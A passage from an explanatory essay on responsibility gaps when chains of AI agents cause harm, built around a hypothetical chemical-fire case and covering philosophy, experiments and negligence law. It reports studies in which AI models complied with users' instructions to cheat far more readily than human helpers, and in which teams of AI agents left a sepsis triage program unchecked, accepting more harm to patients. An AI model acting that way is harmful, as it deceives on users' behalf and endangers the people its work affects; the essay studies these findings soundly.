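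Gogoshin collects several philosophical accounts of what blame is good for: it deters wrongdoing, teaches people to notice moral reasons, invites the wrongdoer to feel remorse, and lets the victim protest how he was treated. Nearly all of these depend on someone having done wrong. If each firm took proper care for the driver's safety, he has no disregard to protest and nobody owes him remorse. Gogoshin goes much further, arguing that the whole practice of blame is flawed and that justice can do without it. But even someone who values blame can accept that little is lost by having nobody to blame when there was no wrongdoing.

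Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, now holds that some gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, no option does justice to every moral consideration, so even a person who chooses well may carry a heavy burden afterwards. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare people that burden, provided they accept that no one is responsible for the result. For example, if two hospitals' agents both request the last batch of a drug and a wholesaler's agent chooses which one gets it, no pharmacist has to decide whose patients go without.

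Somebody still has to decide how the wholesaler's agent ranks requests, and that person makes a version of the same choice in advance. This may be easier to bear, and fairer, because she doesn't know which patients will lose, but the families still have reason to ask her for an explanation. The argument also doesn't apply to the firms in the original solvent case, because they faced no tragic choice. Someone had left the data sheet check switched off, and running it would have wronged nobody.

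### Taking responsibility without being at fault

If there is no culprit, perhaps someone can volunteer for part of the role. Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a commander accept blame and punishment in advance. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, rejects that but defends the more modest idea that a person can make herself answerable for harm an AI system causes, either before or after it happens. Kiener compares this to consent. The vendor's chief executive would give the driver a new claim on her by taking answerability, just as a patient gives a surgeon a new permission by consenting.

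If the chief executive makes herself answerable for the fire, the driver can ask her why the check was optional, expect her to find out what she doesn't know, and complain if her answer is poor. Paying him doesn't meet these demands, and an insurer can cover his loss without caring how the fire started. A firm could pay on condition that nobody discusses the fire, or it could explain everything and still dispute the bill.

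Elinor Mason, whose work Gogoshin summarizes, extends the idea to blameless faults in one's own conduct, such as a bias one can't fully control. She thinks people have reason to take responsibility for these when they value a relationship, as a friend may apologize for an unintended slight. Her account covers only actions that are really a person's own. It could apply to the buyer's decision to delegate its purchasing, but much less clearly to the order the agent then placed. The driver, a stranger who came to collect some parts, has no relationship with the vendor to repair.

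Taking answerability can also be an empty gesture. The vendor's chief executive can't explain the whole exchange unless the supplier shares its log. If she lacks the authority to change the product, she is closer to a scapegoat than to a responsible person. Her declaration adds little if the firm already owes an explanation because it chose to run a risk. It would be most useful in an agent chain because the driver would have one person to ask, instead of five firms that each know part of the story.

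### Being responsible and holding responsible

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), believe the debate has made little progress because it repeats an older disagreement about what responsibility is. On one view, facts about a person, such as what she knew and controlled, determine whether she is responsible, and blame is correct only if it fits those facts. The opposing view, usually traced to P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), holds that being responsible depends on the practice of holding each other responsible, including "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude.

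Matthias and Sparrow need something like the first view, since they set out conditions and then argue that nobody meets them. Of the seven authors Oimann and Tollon examine, none both holds the second view and believes in responsibility gaps. Their sorting is not always convincing, since they count Danaher among those who doubt there is a gap, even though his 2016 argument depends on the claim that often no one deserves blame.

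Their clearest example of the second view is Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020). On their reading, Tigard treats responsibility as a changing set of practices, in which blame is only one response to harm and demanding an answer is another. Technology may disrupt these practices, but people adapt them, so no gap opens. This is partly right about the driver, who can demand answers from all five firms even if he has no reason to resent any of them. But people can also adapt their practices badly, and might get into the habit of blaming whoever typed the last instruction, in this case the purchasing manager. Defenders of Strawson's approach reply that blame must be fitting as well as common. The natural explanation for why blaming her would not be fitting is that she could not have known about the new formula, but this relies on the knowledge condition again. Tigard can accept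 such a condition, but then there may be cases in which nobody meets it.

Some philosophers now want to revise the concept itself. At *Beyond Responsibility*, an FAU workshop in Erlangen in April 2026, Oimann argued for clarifying the foundations of existing theories and revising them where necessary, without abandoning them. Giulio Mecacci and Lotte van Elteren added a fifth gap, in "vulnerability", and drew attention to people's sense of being in control. Someone who works alongside an automated system may misjudge how much she contributed to the result, and so accept too much responsibility or too little. Eleonora Catena and Björn Lundgren proposed a general definition of AI "gaps", a growing group that now includes gaps in achievement, authorship and autonomy.

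Revising the definition of "responsible" can make people talk more precisely, but it can't settle every question. If philosophers agreed to call every deployer "responsible" for its agents, there would be no responsibility gaps by definition. The driver could still ask whether the buyer had done anything that deserves punishment, and he couldn't answer that from the new definition.

### Experiments on delegation

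The older disagreement also affects what experiments can prove. If responsibility depends on practice, then evidence about whom people blame is relevant to who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon point out that this is awkward for Tigard, because several studies find that people are willing to blame robots. In one of them, by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds (2006), which Danaher describes, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy and blamed it less when it explained what it was doing. But explaining its actions does not change whether a robot is a moral agent. Danaher warns, based on such results, that a company could avoid blame by designing robots that attract it.

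Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of experiments on how people behave when they delegate, described in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In one, they asked 597 people to report ten private die rolls and paid them one US cent per point, so people could earn more by lying. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three told a machine how to report them.

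| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote an explicit rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave much the same results. Köbis and colleagues think a vague instruction makes cheating easier on the conscience, because the person never has to spell out the lie. Delegating to a machine did not by itself produce the largest effect. When 390 other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they were not significantly more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a human helper.

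The AI helpers, however, were much more willing to cheat than the human ones. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time. Across this task and a similar one about tax, human helpers complied with only about 25 to 40 percent of such instructions, although refusing cost them money. Adding an explicit ban on false reports to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most. These models are several generations old, so the rates may not hold for current agents. The results for the dial are less likely to become outdated, since they concern what people choose when they can leave the details to a machine.

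The experiments measured cheating, so they don't establish who deserves blame. Cheating is not less culpable because 85 percent of people do it when they have a dial. Whether a vague instruction is a better excuse than an explicit one depends on what the person intended and what she should have expected, and the percentages don't show either. The stakes were also only a few cents, and each participant dealt with one helper rather than a chain of firms.

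The buyer in the solvent case did not want anyone to cheat. But like the dial, the instruction to "keep the bath supplied at the lowest cost" sets a goal without making the buyer think about how the agent will reach it. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim such ignorance. For example, the vendor could have required the purchasing manager to list the properties a substitute must share with the usual solvent before the agent could accept one.

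## When many firms contribute to one harm

If one company had made the model, the agent, the catalogue and the solvent, and had heated the bath, someone there would have known each fact that mattered. Most people would readily call that company careless. The same mistakes are easier to excuse when they are spread across five firms. In a post for a law journal's blog, Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues that emerging liability rules still assume a single agent.

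The problem of many hands is much older than AI agents. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, first published in 1980, Thompson (2014) asked who is responsible for a government policy when many officials contributed to it in different ways. He thinks the usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top or the organization as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility. He would ask whether each official helped to cause the result and did so willingly. Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to software in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to her four barriers to accountability: many hands, the habit of dismissing bugs, the temptation to blame the computer, and companies' ability to own software without being liable for it.

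By Thompson's standard, people are not excused just because others also contributed to the harm. The out-of-date catalogue does not make the vendor's decision to leave the data-sheet check optional any easier to defend. But Thompson also asks whether each person helped cause the result, and sometimes everyone can truthfully say that it would have happened whatever they did.

### When no one could have prevented it

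Jiang and Naumov's *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines a party as responsible for an outcome if it could have taken an action that would have prevented it, whatever the others did. There is a responsibility gap when no party meets this condition for a bad outcome, and diffusion of responsibility when several do.

One of their examples is clemency for prisoners on death row, which in many US states requires the support of both a clemency board and the governor. If both refuse and the prisoner later turns out to be innocent, each can point out that its support alone would not have saved him.

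The solvent case has the same structure if an order is safe only when the supplier attaches the new data sheet and the buyer has switched on the check that reads it.

| | Buyer leaves the check off | Buyer switches the check on |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier withholds the sheet | Fire | Fire |
| Supplier attaches the sheet | Fire | No fire |

If the two firms choose independently, neither can guarantee safety, because the other might not do its part, so every fire in the table is a responsibility gap. This can change if the firms act in turn. A buyer who decides last and knows that the supplier has provided the sheet can prevent the fire, and is responsible if it doesn't. But if the supplier has withheld the sheet, the buyer's check can't prevent the fire, and the gap remains.

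In the original case, the buyer left the check off before the supplier attached the sheet. By this definition nobody is responsible, since the buyer could not have been sure that a sheet would arrive. That is hard to accept, because the sheet did arrive and the check would have caught the problem. Requiring certainty is too demanding for anyone who depends on other people. Hu and colleagues' measure of causal contribution works better because it depends only on what difference the buyer's decision made in the actual circumstances.

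But their measure fails if the supplier withholds the sheet and the buyer also leaves the check off. The fire would still happen if only one of them decided differently, so neither firm made a difference. Jiang and Naumov mention another view, that each party is responsible because it did something that made the bad outcome certain. This seems closer to the truth about carelessness, since a firm that neglects a precaution is still careless when another firm neglects one too.

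Diffusion arises when either of two precautions would have been enough. Suppose suppliers always attach the sheet, and the check runs if the vendor makes it compulsory or the buyer switches it on. A fire happens only if the vendor leaves the check optional and the buyer leaves it off, so either firm could have prevented the fire alone, and each can blame the other. Duplicate precautions therefore tend to produce diffusion, rather than the gaps that tend to arise when precautions depend on each other. A long agent chain probably contains both kinds of precaution, so it may produce both problems.

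These verdicts also depend on which options the table includes. The buyer could have managed without an AI agent and the supplier could have refused to sell, and either decision would certainly have prevented this fire. Adding those options changes the verdict from a gap to diffusion. The definition also does not measure blame. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry too heavy to stop in time ran into him and broke his neck. The definition makes the uncle responsible for the injury, because he could have avoided the collision by driving on and the lorry driver could not have avoided it.

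A procedure can be designed to have exactly one responsible party. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that two decision-makers can avoid diffusion only if one of them decides alone. A larger group has to elect one member who then decides alone. Jiang and Naumov find more ways to avoid diffusion when people act in turn. In their example, judges disqualify a dance team of two men and one woman unless the woman wears the same colour as one of the men. If she chooses last, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible for a mismatch.

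The equivalent in an agent chain is a final check by someone who can see all the earlier steps and stop the order. In the solvent case, the purchasing agent came closest to this position because it held both relevant documents. A human clerk in the same position would have been an obvious person to blame, so here the use of an AI agent adds to the ordinary problem of many hands.

Large networks are harder to check. Jiang and Naumov prove that testing a procedure for gaps or diffusion is NP-hard, even if everyone acts once in a fixed order, so no efficient general method exists unless P equals NP. Five firms with two options each have only 32 combinations, which are easy to check, but a marketplace with hundreds of agents could be too large.

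### The accountability horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a more ambitious result. They set four conditions for a legitimate division of responsibility:

1. Only parties that causally affected the outcome receive a share.
2. No party's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given that party's own action and information.
3. At least one party receives more than a trivial share.
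4. The shares add up to one.

The theorem concerns *n* parties, some human and some artificial, that influence each other in a loop. For each AI agent, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two quantities: how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest such product in the loop. They argue that, for some outcomes of the loop, no party can foresee the result with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the second condition, the shares then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). By the fourth they must add up to one, which is impossible if

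Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

For a loop of three, the limit on Λ is about 0.67. In one example, a trading system has a Λ of 0.62, just under that limit. If Λ rises to 0.70, the three shares can total at most 3 × 0.30 = 0.90, leaving a tenth of the responsibility unassigned.

Most agent chains probably fall outside the theorem, because it requires a loop that includes both a human and an AI agent. One-way chains are exempt however autonomous they are. No human took part between the stock system's signal and the solvent order. The two firms' agents did respond to each other, but a loop of machines alone doesn't count. A manager who reviewed draft orders and sent them back for changes would have created the right kind of loop, but her review would also have made the agent less autonomous. The theorem more plausibly applies to a trading desk where people and agents react to each other all day. Nobody has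 yet measured Λ in a working system. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their result on 3,000 randomly generated systems, and acknowledge that this checks only the model's internal consistency.

A more basic problem is that the conditions can conflict even when one person acts alone. Suppose a motorist speeds through a village, knowing that she has a one in a hundred chance of hitting somebody. If she does, the second condition limits her share to 0.01, while the fourth requires the shares to add up to one. Nobody else contributed, so the conditions cannot all hold. Yet she is clearly culpable, and the case involves no AI and no loop. The probability of a harm does not normally cap how much blame a person can receive for it. The theorem seems to reveal a conflict between its own conditions more than a limit on accountability for AI.

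### Too few responsible parties, or too many

Scholars also disagree about whether AI creates a new problem. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that it does not, because the AI responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to collective agency. An earlier summary, *Uncovering the Gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2024), sets out three conceptions of an AI system. If the system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, it should be understood on the model of a responsible group. If it is a moral agent that cannot bear responsibility, or is not a moral agent, only the many humans around it remain as candidates for responsibility. If present machines cannot be culpable, the AI responsibility gap is for now a problem of many hands.

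This fits most of the solvent case. The relevant facts were divided among the firms, and they could have been divided in much the same way with paper catalogues and human clerks. But the reduction is incomplete, because Matthias's argument still applies when one programmer builds, trains and uses an agent entirely by herself and it causes a kind of harm that nobody could have foreseen. Llorca Albareda does allow that AI has special features, such as new things to be responsible for, including huge databases and training criteria.

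Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), draws nearly the opposite lesson from the number of contributors, that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. By responsibility he means answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type. Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to say the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of how he drove, even if he can only tell them that he took every care and still failed to prevent the death.

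If Kiener is right, all five firms probably owe the injured haulage driver an answer, however small their contributions. He denies that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices for everyone as more people join in, although Tibebu and Shemtaga's fourth condition assumes that it is. If two assassins each fire a fatal bullet at the same moment, both are fully responsible. If both bullets are needed to kill the victim, each assassin is still answerable for the whole death, because a death cannot be divided. A smaller contribution may weaken the duty to answer, but it does not remove it.

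Kiener's account handles the fire that "would have happened anyway" better than a table of guarantees does. However, he sets aside the special difficulties of omissions, and most of the failures in the solvent case were omissions, such as a check nobody switched on or an entry nobody updated.

Kiener also thinks that an abundance of answerable people creates a dilemma, because there are too many to question them all, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Neither problem is very troubling here. An accident investigator could question five firms, though not every contributor to a large open-source project. Starting with the firm that holds the most useful log is not arbitrary either. Kiener allows victims to approach the larger contributors first, which gives them a principled way to choose. He adds that someone who volunteers to answer for the harm cannot complain of being singled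 out, so taking responsibility is useful even among people who are already answerable. How the firms should divide the damages is a separate question.

### One firm and a chain of strangers

Da Silva (2024) observes in *Responsibility Gaps* that philosophers also debate these gaps in governments and corporations. One response is to hold the organization itself responsible. Christian List, partly in work with Philip Pettit, has argued that a group can be an agent in its own right if it has an organized way of forming judgments and acting on them.

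A hypothetical vote shows why the group's judgment can differ from its members'. Three of the vendor's managers agree that the data-sheet check should stay optional only if customers know their own chemicals and the agent rarely skips the sheet.

| | Do customers know their chemicals? | Does the agent rarely skip the sheet? | Should the check be optional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
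| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the firm votes on the two reasons, the check becomes optional, although most of the managers think it should be compulsory. Two of them can protest that they disagreed with the result, but the firm can't, because it chose the procedure and could have asked for more test results before voting. Jiang and Naumov report a proof by Braham and van Hees that, for decisions of this kind, only a dictatorship can rule out both responsibility gaps and "fragmentation", in which different people are responsible for different aspects of the result. Holding the firm responsible avoids the need for a dictator. A manager who hid the test results would also be culpable, so holding the firm responsible need not excuse the managers, as Thompson might fear it would.

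The solvent chain has nothing comparable, because the five firms never adopted a common procedure and nobody had the authority to decide for all of them. The two agents agreed on a price, but each was bargaining for its own side. Calling the chain a group agent would give the haulage driver a name for the culprit, but the chain would still have no assets, no spokesman and no way to change its conduct.

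*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three settings by how much governance the agents share. One organization may govern every agent, several may share an environment under agreed rules, or the agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. List's proposal fits the first setting. It might partly fit the second, such as a marketplace with agreed rules, if the operator can require a dated flash point for every chemical and can answer for that requirement. Reid and colleagues expect failures on the open internet that no single organization's controls can address.

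### When AI agents leave the problem to each other

Even within one organization, there can be work that no AI agent takes responsibility for. *Aligning AI Teams* (Siddarth Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In its software tasks, each team had one AI project manager and eight AI programmers, which had separate conversations but shared a folder of files.

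One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict, because catching enough cases means treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each, an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept in order to save money.

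Teams of agents generally accepted more harm than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs written by teams caught a much smaller share of sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent, a difference of 59 percentage points. The difference was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 points or less with two less capable models. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, the difference was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other four models. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing a single agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

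To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tried the finished sepsis program on real data, noticed the danger to patients and attempted a repair. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the models, single agents had an average advantage of 24 points over teams. After the analysis took these behaviours into account, the advantage fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for what happens when bystanders leave an emergency to each other. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the difference only with Opus 4.7.

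Here the phrase describes the agents' behaviour and does not imply that they are responsible for anything. Each agent followed its instructions by keeping to its own part of the program. But the people who assemble such a team can now foresee that nobody may check the whole program.

They can also do something about it. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one agent became the safety lead, with permission to change any file.

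In the solvent chain, no one could have appointed a safety lead for all five firms. Their agents also had private files and partly opposed interests, while the agents in the experiments cooperated. These differences give reason to suspect that checks are missed more often between firms than within one, but the experiments did not test this and used only Anthropic's models.

### The person nearest the machine

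If a firm gives the final check to a human, she may take the blame for everyone else. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

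A common example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car in self-driving mode hit her at night as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and reduced its test crews from two people to one. The board gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

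In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The Uber safety driver is only partly an example of a crumple zone, because her job was to watch the road and she wasn't doing it. But Uber had asked one person to watch a machine that seldom needed her, and people's attention predictably drifts in such work. The company had also removed two safeguards that could have made up for a lapse. Her fault does not excuse Uber's, just as the buyer's would not excuse the vendor's. Whether a company can be guilty of a crime when its knowledge is spread among its employees is a separate legal question.

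In the final seconds, only Vasquez could still have stopped the car. A procedure that makes one person at the end responsible can be unfair to her, even if it looks tidy. Blaming the machine is no better because, according to an article on AIhub, appeals to a system's "autonomous nature" distract from human decisions about its training, permissions and use.

The buyer's purchasing manager could easily end up in the same position as Vasquez. If the vendor had made her approve every order, she would have been the last person able to stop this one, but the agent's summary would have misled her. Holding her responsible for the final check would be fair only if she could also see the supplier's data sheet and had the time and authority to refuse the order.

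## Negligence and the proof of cause

The driver's most direct way to recover his 60,000 euros is a claim in negligence, the law's general remedy for careless harm. He has no contract with any of the five firms, and he cannot sue the purchasing agent, which is not a legal person and owns nothing. According to Solicitors Journal, no court decision seems to be directly on harm caused by an AI agent. But in disputes over trading software and ticket machines, judges have looked for the person or company behind the machine.

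A claimant in negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, that this kind of harm was foreseeable, and that the law compensates this kind of damage. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of practising lawyers and academics, published a non-binding statement on how English law applies to AI. The taskforce concluded that existing law, chiefly contract and negligence, can handle many cases but needs some adaptation.

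### Duties to strangers and the standard of care

People can owe a duty of care to strangers. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords let a woman sue the maker of a bottle of ginger beer that a friend had bought her and that allegedly contained a dead snail. California starts from an even broader rule. According to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill".

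Duty is probably the easiest element for the driver to prove. The buyer let him onto its premises, the supplier sold a flammable liquid, and the vendor knew that customers used its agent to buy chemicals. The lab is more remote. It sells a general-purpose model to firms that build many different products, and a court might hesitate to make it liable to everyone those products affect.

The vendor sold an agent that could place orders without the check, just as a carmaker might sell a car without a seat belt. This weakens the defence the vendor could argue, that it merely failed to make a check compulsory and that English law seldom requires anyone to protect a stranger from harm by others. The catalogue firm has a slightly better version of this defence because its figure was correct when first published, but it kept publishing the figure after the formula changed.

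A firm breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable firm in its position would. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents define how careful AI companies must be. Solicitors Journal raises the question of what reasonable care means when a deployer cannot predict its system's behaviour.

A formula from the American judge Learned Hand gives a partial answer. In a 1947 case about a loose barge, he suggested that leaving out a precaution is careless if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

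B < P × L.

Suppose the data-sheet check costs 1 euro per order in computing and delay, and that without it one in 10,000 orders for a substitute chemical leads to a fire like this one. The loss from a fire, counting both the driver's injury and the damage to the buyer's plant, is 260,000 euros. The expected loss, P × L, is therefore 26 euros per order, so the check is clearly worth running. The vendor cannot know P exactly, but the check is worthwhile unless the chance of a fire is below one in 260,000.

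A chain of firms complicates negligence because the care each firm should take depends on what it can expect from the others. The vendor expected customers who buy chemicals to switch on the check, and the buyer expected the default settings to be safe. Courts often let a firm rely on others until it has reason to doubt them. The vendor had reason to doubt because its agent had skipped data sheets in tests. The buyer may not have known about the tests, but it put an unfamiliar liquid into a warm bath without reading the data sheet, which was careless regardless of who placed the order.

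### Cause, and an agent that acts in between

The driver must also show that the fire would probably not have happened without the breach. This looks easy to show against the vendor, since any working comparison of 15 °C with 45 °C would have stopped the order. It is harder to show against the catalogue firm, because the purchasing agent ignored the correct flash point in the data sheet and might also have ignored a correct catalogue entry.

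An expert could try to find out by rerunning the purchase. Suppose that with the outdated entry the agent orders the liquid in 95 of 100 runs, and with a corrected entry in 60. By Hu and colleagues' measure, the outdated entry contributed 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 to the order. A court needs a different number, the probability that this particular order depended on the outdated entry. Let p₁ be the share of runs that end in an order with the outdated entry and p₀ the share with the corrected one. If a corrected entry never makes the agent more likely to buy, the probability is

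(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 0.35 / 0.95 ≈ 0.37.

That is less than half, so the driver would lose against the catalogue firm, even though its mistake made the order much more likely. If the corrected entry had reduced the orders to 20 in 100, the probability would be 0.79 and he would win. In general, he wins only if the breach more than doubled the chance of the order. English courts have sometimes used a similar test for industrial diseases, where nobody can tell what caused a particular worker's illness.

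The catalogue firm could also argue that other firms' agents broke the link between its mistake and the fire. The supplier's sales agent confirmed that the liquid was suitable for degreasing, and the purchasing agent then failed to read the data sheet. Lawyers call this an intervening act. It usually frees an earlier wrongdoer from liability only if it was very hard to foresee, or if someone who knew of the danger freely chose to go ahead.

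Neither description fits the two agents well. A catalogue firm should expect customers to rely on its catalogue without checking further, and nobody at the buyer knew about the new flash point. The result would probably be different if the purchasing manager had read the data sheet and approved the order anyway. Whether a deployer counts as knowing what a document in its agent's files says is a harder question, and the answer depends on the rules for attributing an agent's acts and knowledge to a firm.

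### When the defendants hold the logs

The driver has to prove all this from logs that the vendor and the supplier hold. A court can order both firms to hand them over, and in the United States a judge may penalize a firm that destroyed evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit. But these powers don't help the driver if the firms never recorded the logs. The reruns would also need the same version of the model, which the lab may have withdrawn by the trial, and an expert the driver may be unable to afford.

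Courts have occasionally relieved claimants of this burden. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit his eye. He could not prove whose it was, so the Supreme Court of California required each hunter to show that it was not his. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The same court let him proceed against the doctors and nurses together, because he had been unconscious and they were the ones who could explain what had happened.

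Like the patient, the driver wants to sue the people who could explain his injury. But the medical staff had all been looking after one patient, and courts have been cautious about extending the rule to loosely connected defendants. The catalogue firm would say that it never had charge of the driver's safety and knows no more about the two agents' conversation than he does. The hunters had both been careless, so the driver would probably need some evidence that each of the five firms was careless before they have to disprove anything.

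In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to deal with part of this problem. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission later withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new attempt.

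### Foreseeable harm and purely financial loss

A firm that carelessly causes a fire is not always liable for it. In the *Wagon Mound* case of 1961, a ship spilled furnace oil into Sydney harbour, and sparks from welding set it alight. The Privy Council held that the ship's operator did not have to pay for the burnt wharf, because it could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. Only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, as with the usual knowledge condition for blame.

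Fire is an obvious danger of a flammable solvent, so the supplier, the catalogue firm and the buyer would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. The vendor would too, because it knew its customers bought chemicals. The lab knew only that its model sometimes skipped checks in long tasks, which could lead to almost any harm or none. If a court requires the harm to have been foreseeable in more specific terms, the claim against the lab is the most likely to fail on foreseeability.

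The last element, damage, is no obstacle for the driver, because courts routinely compensate burns and the wages lost while they heal. But in English law, people who lose only money, without injury or property damage, usually cannot recover it in negligence. This rule would apply to one of the buyer's customers that loses 30,000 euros because its parts never arrive.

*Spartan Steel v Martin*, an English case from the early 1970s, shows which financial losses can be recovered in negligence. A contractor's workers cut a power cable, and a nearby factory had to stop its furnace. The factory recovered £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It did not recover £1,767 of profit on four further batches that it could not melt during the power cut, because that loss did not result from property damage. One reason for the rule is that a single mistake can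 cost a huge number of people money. German law has a similar limit, but French law has no such general rule.

An exception applies to careless statements if the speaker took on responsibility towards the person who relied on them. The catalogue firm's entry may not qualify, because the firm did not know who would use it or for what, and its terms may well disclaim responsibility.

This limit matters more for AI agents than the solvent case suggests. Most agents handle data, bookings and payments, so their mistakes will typically cost money without injuring anyone. If the purchasing agent had ordered a harmless liquid that didn't clean the parts, the buyer might have lost a week's production. The buyer could have relied on its contract with the vendor, but its customers would probably have had no claim in negligence against any firm in the chain.

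### Dividing the driver's 60,000 euros

Suppose the driver proves his case against three firms, and the court sets their fault at 50 percent for the buyer, 30 percent for the vendor and 20 percent for the catalogue firm. The court clears the lab, which had warned its customers, and the supplier, whose sales agent had sent the correct data sheet. Another judge might blame the supplier for not pointing out the new formula. The vendor is insolvent and pays nothing.

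If each firm is liable only for its own share, the driver receives 30,000 euros from the buyer and 12,000 from the catalogue firm, and loses the vendor's 18,000. Under joint and several liability, he can collect the whole 60,000 from either solvent firm, which can then claim a contribution from the other. The two firms share the vendor's 18,000 in proportion to their fault, 5 to 2.

| | Share of fault | Pays if liable only for its share | Pays under joint and several liability |
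|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 50% | €30,000 | €42,857 |
| Vendor (insolvent) | 30% | €0 | €0 |
| Catalogue firm | 20% | €12,000 | €17,143 |
| Driver receives | | €42,000 | €60,000 |

England uses joint and several liability for an injury like this one. California uses it for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but makes each defendant liable only for its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain. If 40,000 euros of the driver's loss were economic and 20,000 were for pain, he would receive the full 40,000 and 70 percent of the 20,000, a total of 54,000.

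The argument for joint and several liability is that somebody has to bear the risk of the vendor's insolvency, and the driver is the worst placed to do so. The buyer at least chose the vendor and could have asked whether it was insured. The argument is weaker against the catalogue firm, which would owe the full 60,000 for only a fifth of the fault if the buyer were insolvent too. Firms in that position may stop serving AI agents or demand protection in their contracts. Still, the rule seems fairer than leaving the loss with the driver, who did nothing wrong.

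The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US Senate bill on product liability, would let a deployer ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). If the developer is insolvent, the deployer might therefore have to stay in the case.

### What AB 316 changes

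Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. The rule, passed in 2025 as Assembly Bill 316 and now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly caused harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

The vendor could not, for example, escape liability by saying that the agent itself decided to skip the data sheet. A law-firm commentary, Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, reports that some developers had tried similar arguments and calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The defence was probably weak already, because courts readily look for the person or company responsible for what a machine does.

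The section leaves most other defences open. The California Legislature added amendments in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or firms. The vendor may therefore blame the outdated catalogue entry, point to the buyer's decision to leave the check off, or argue that nobody could have expected the agent's behaviour.

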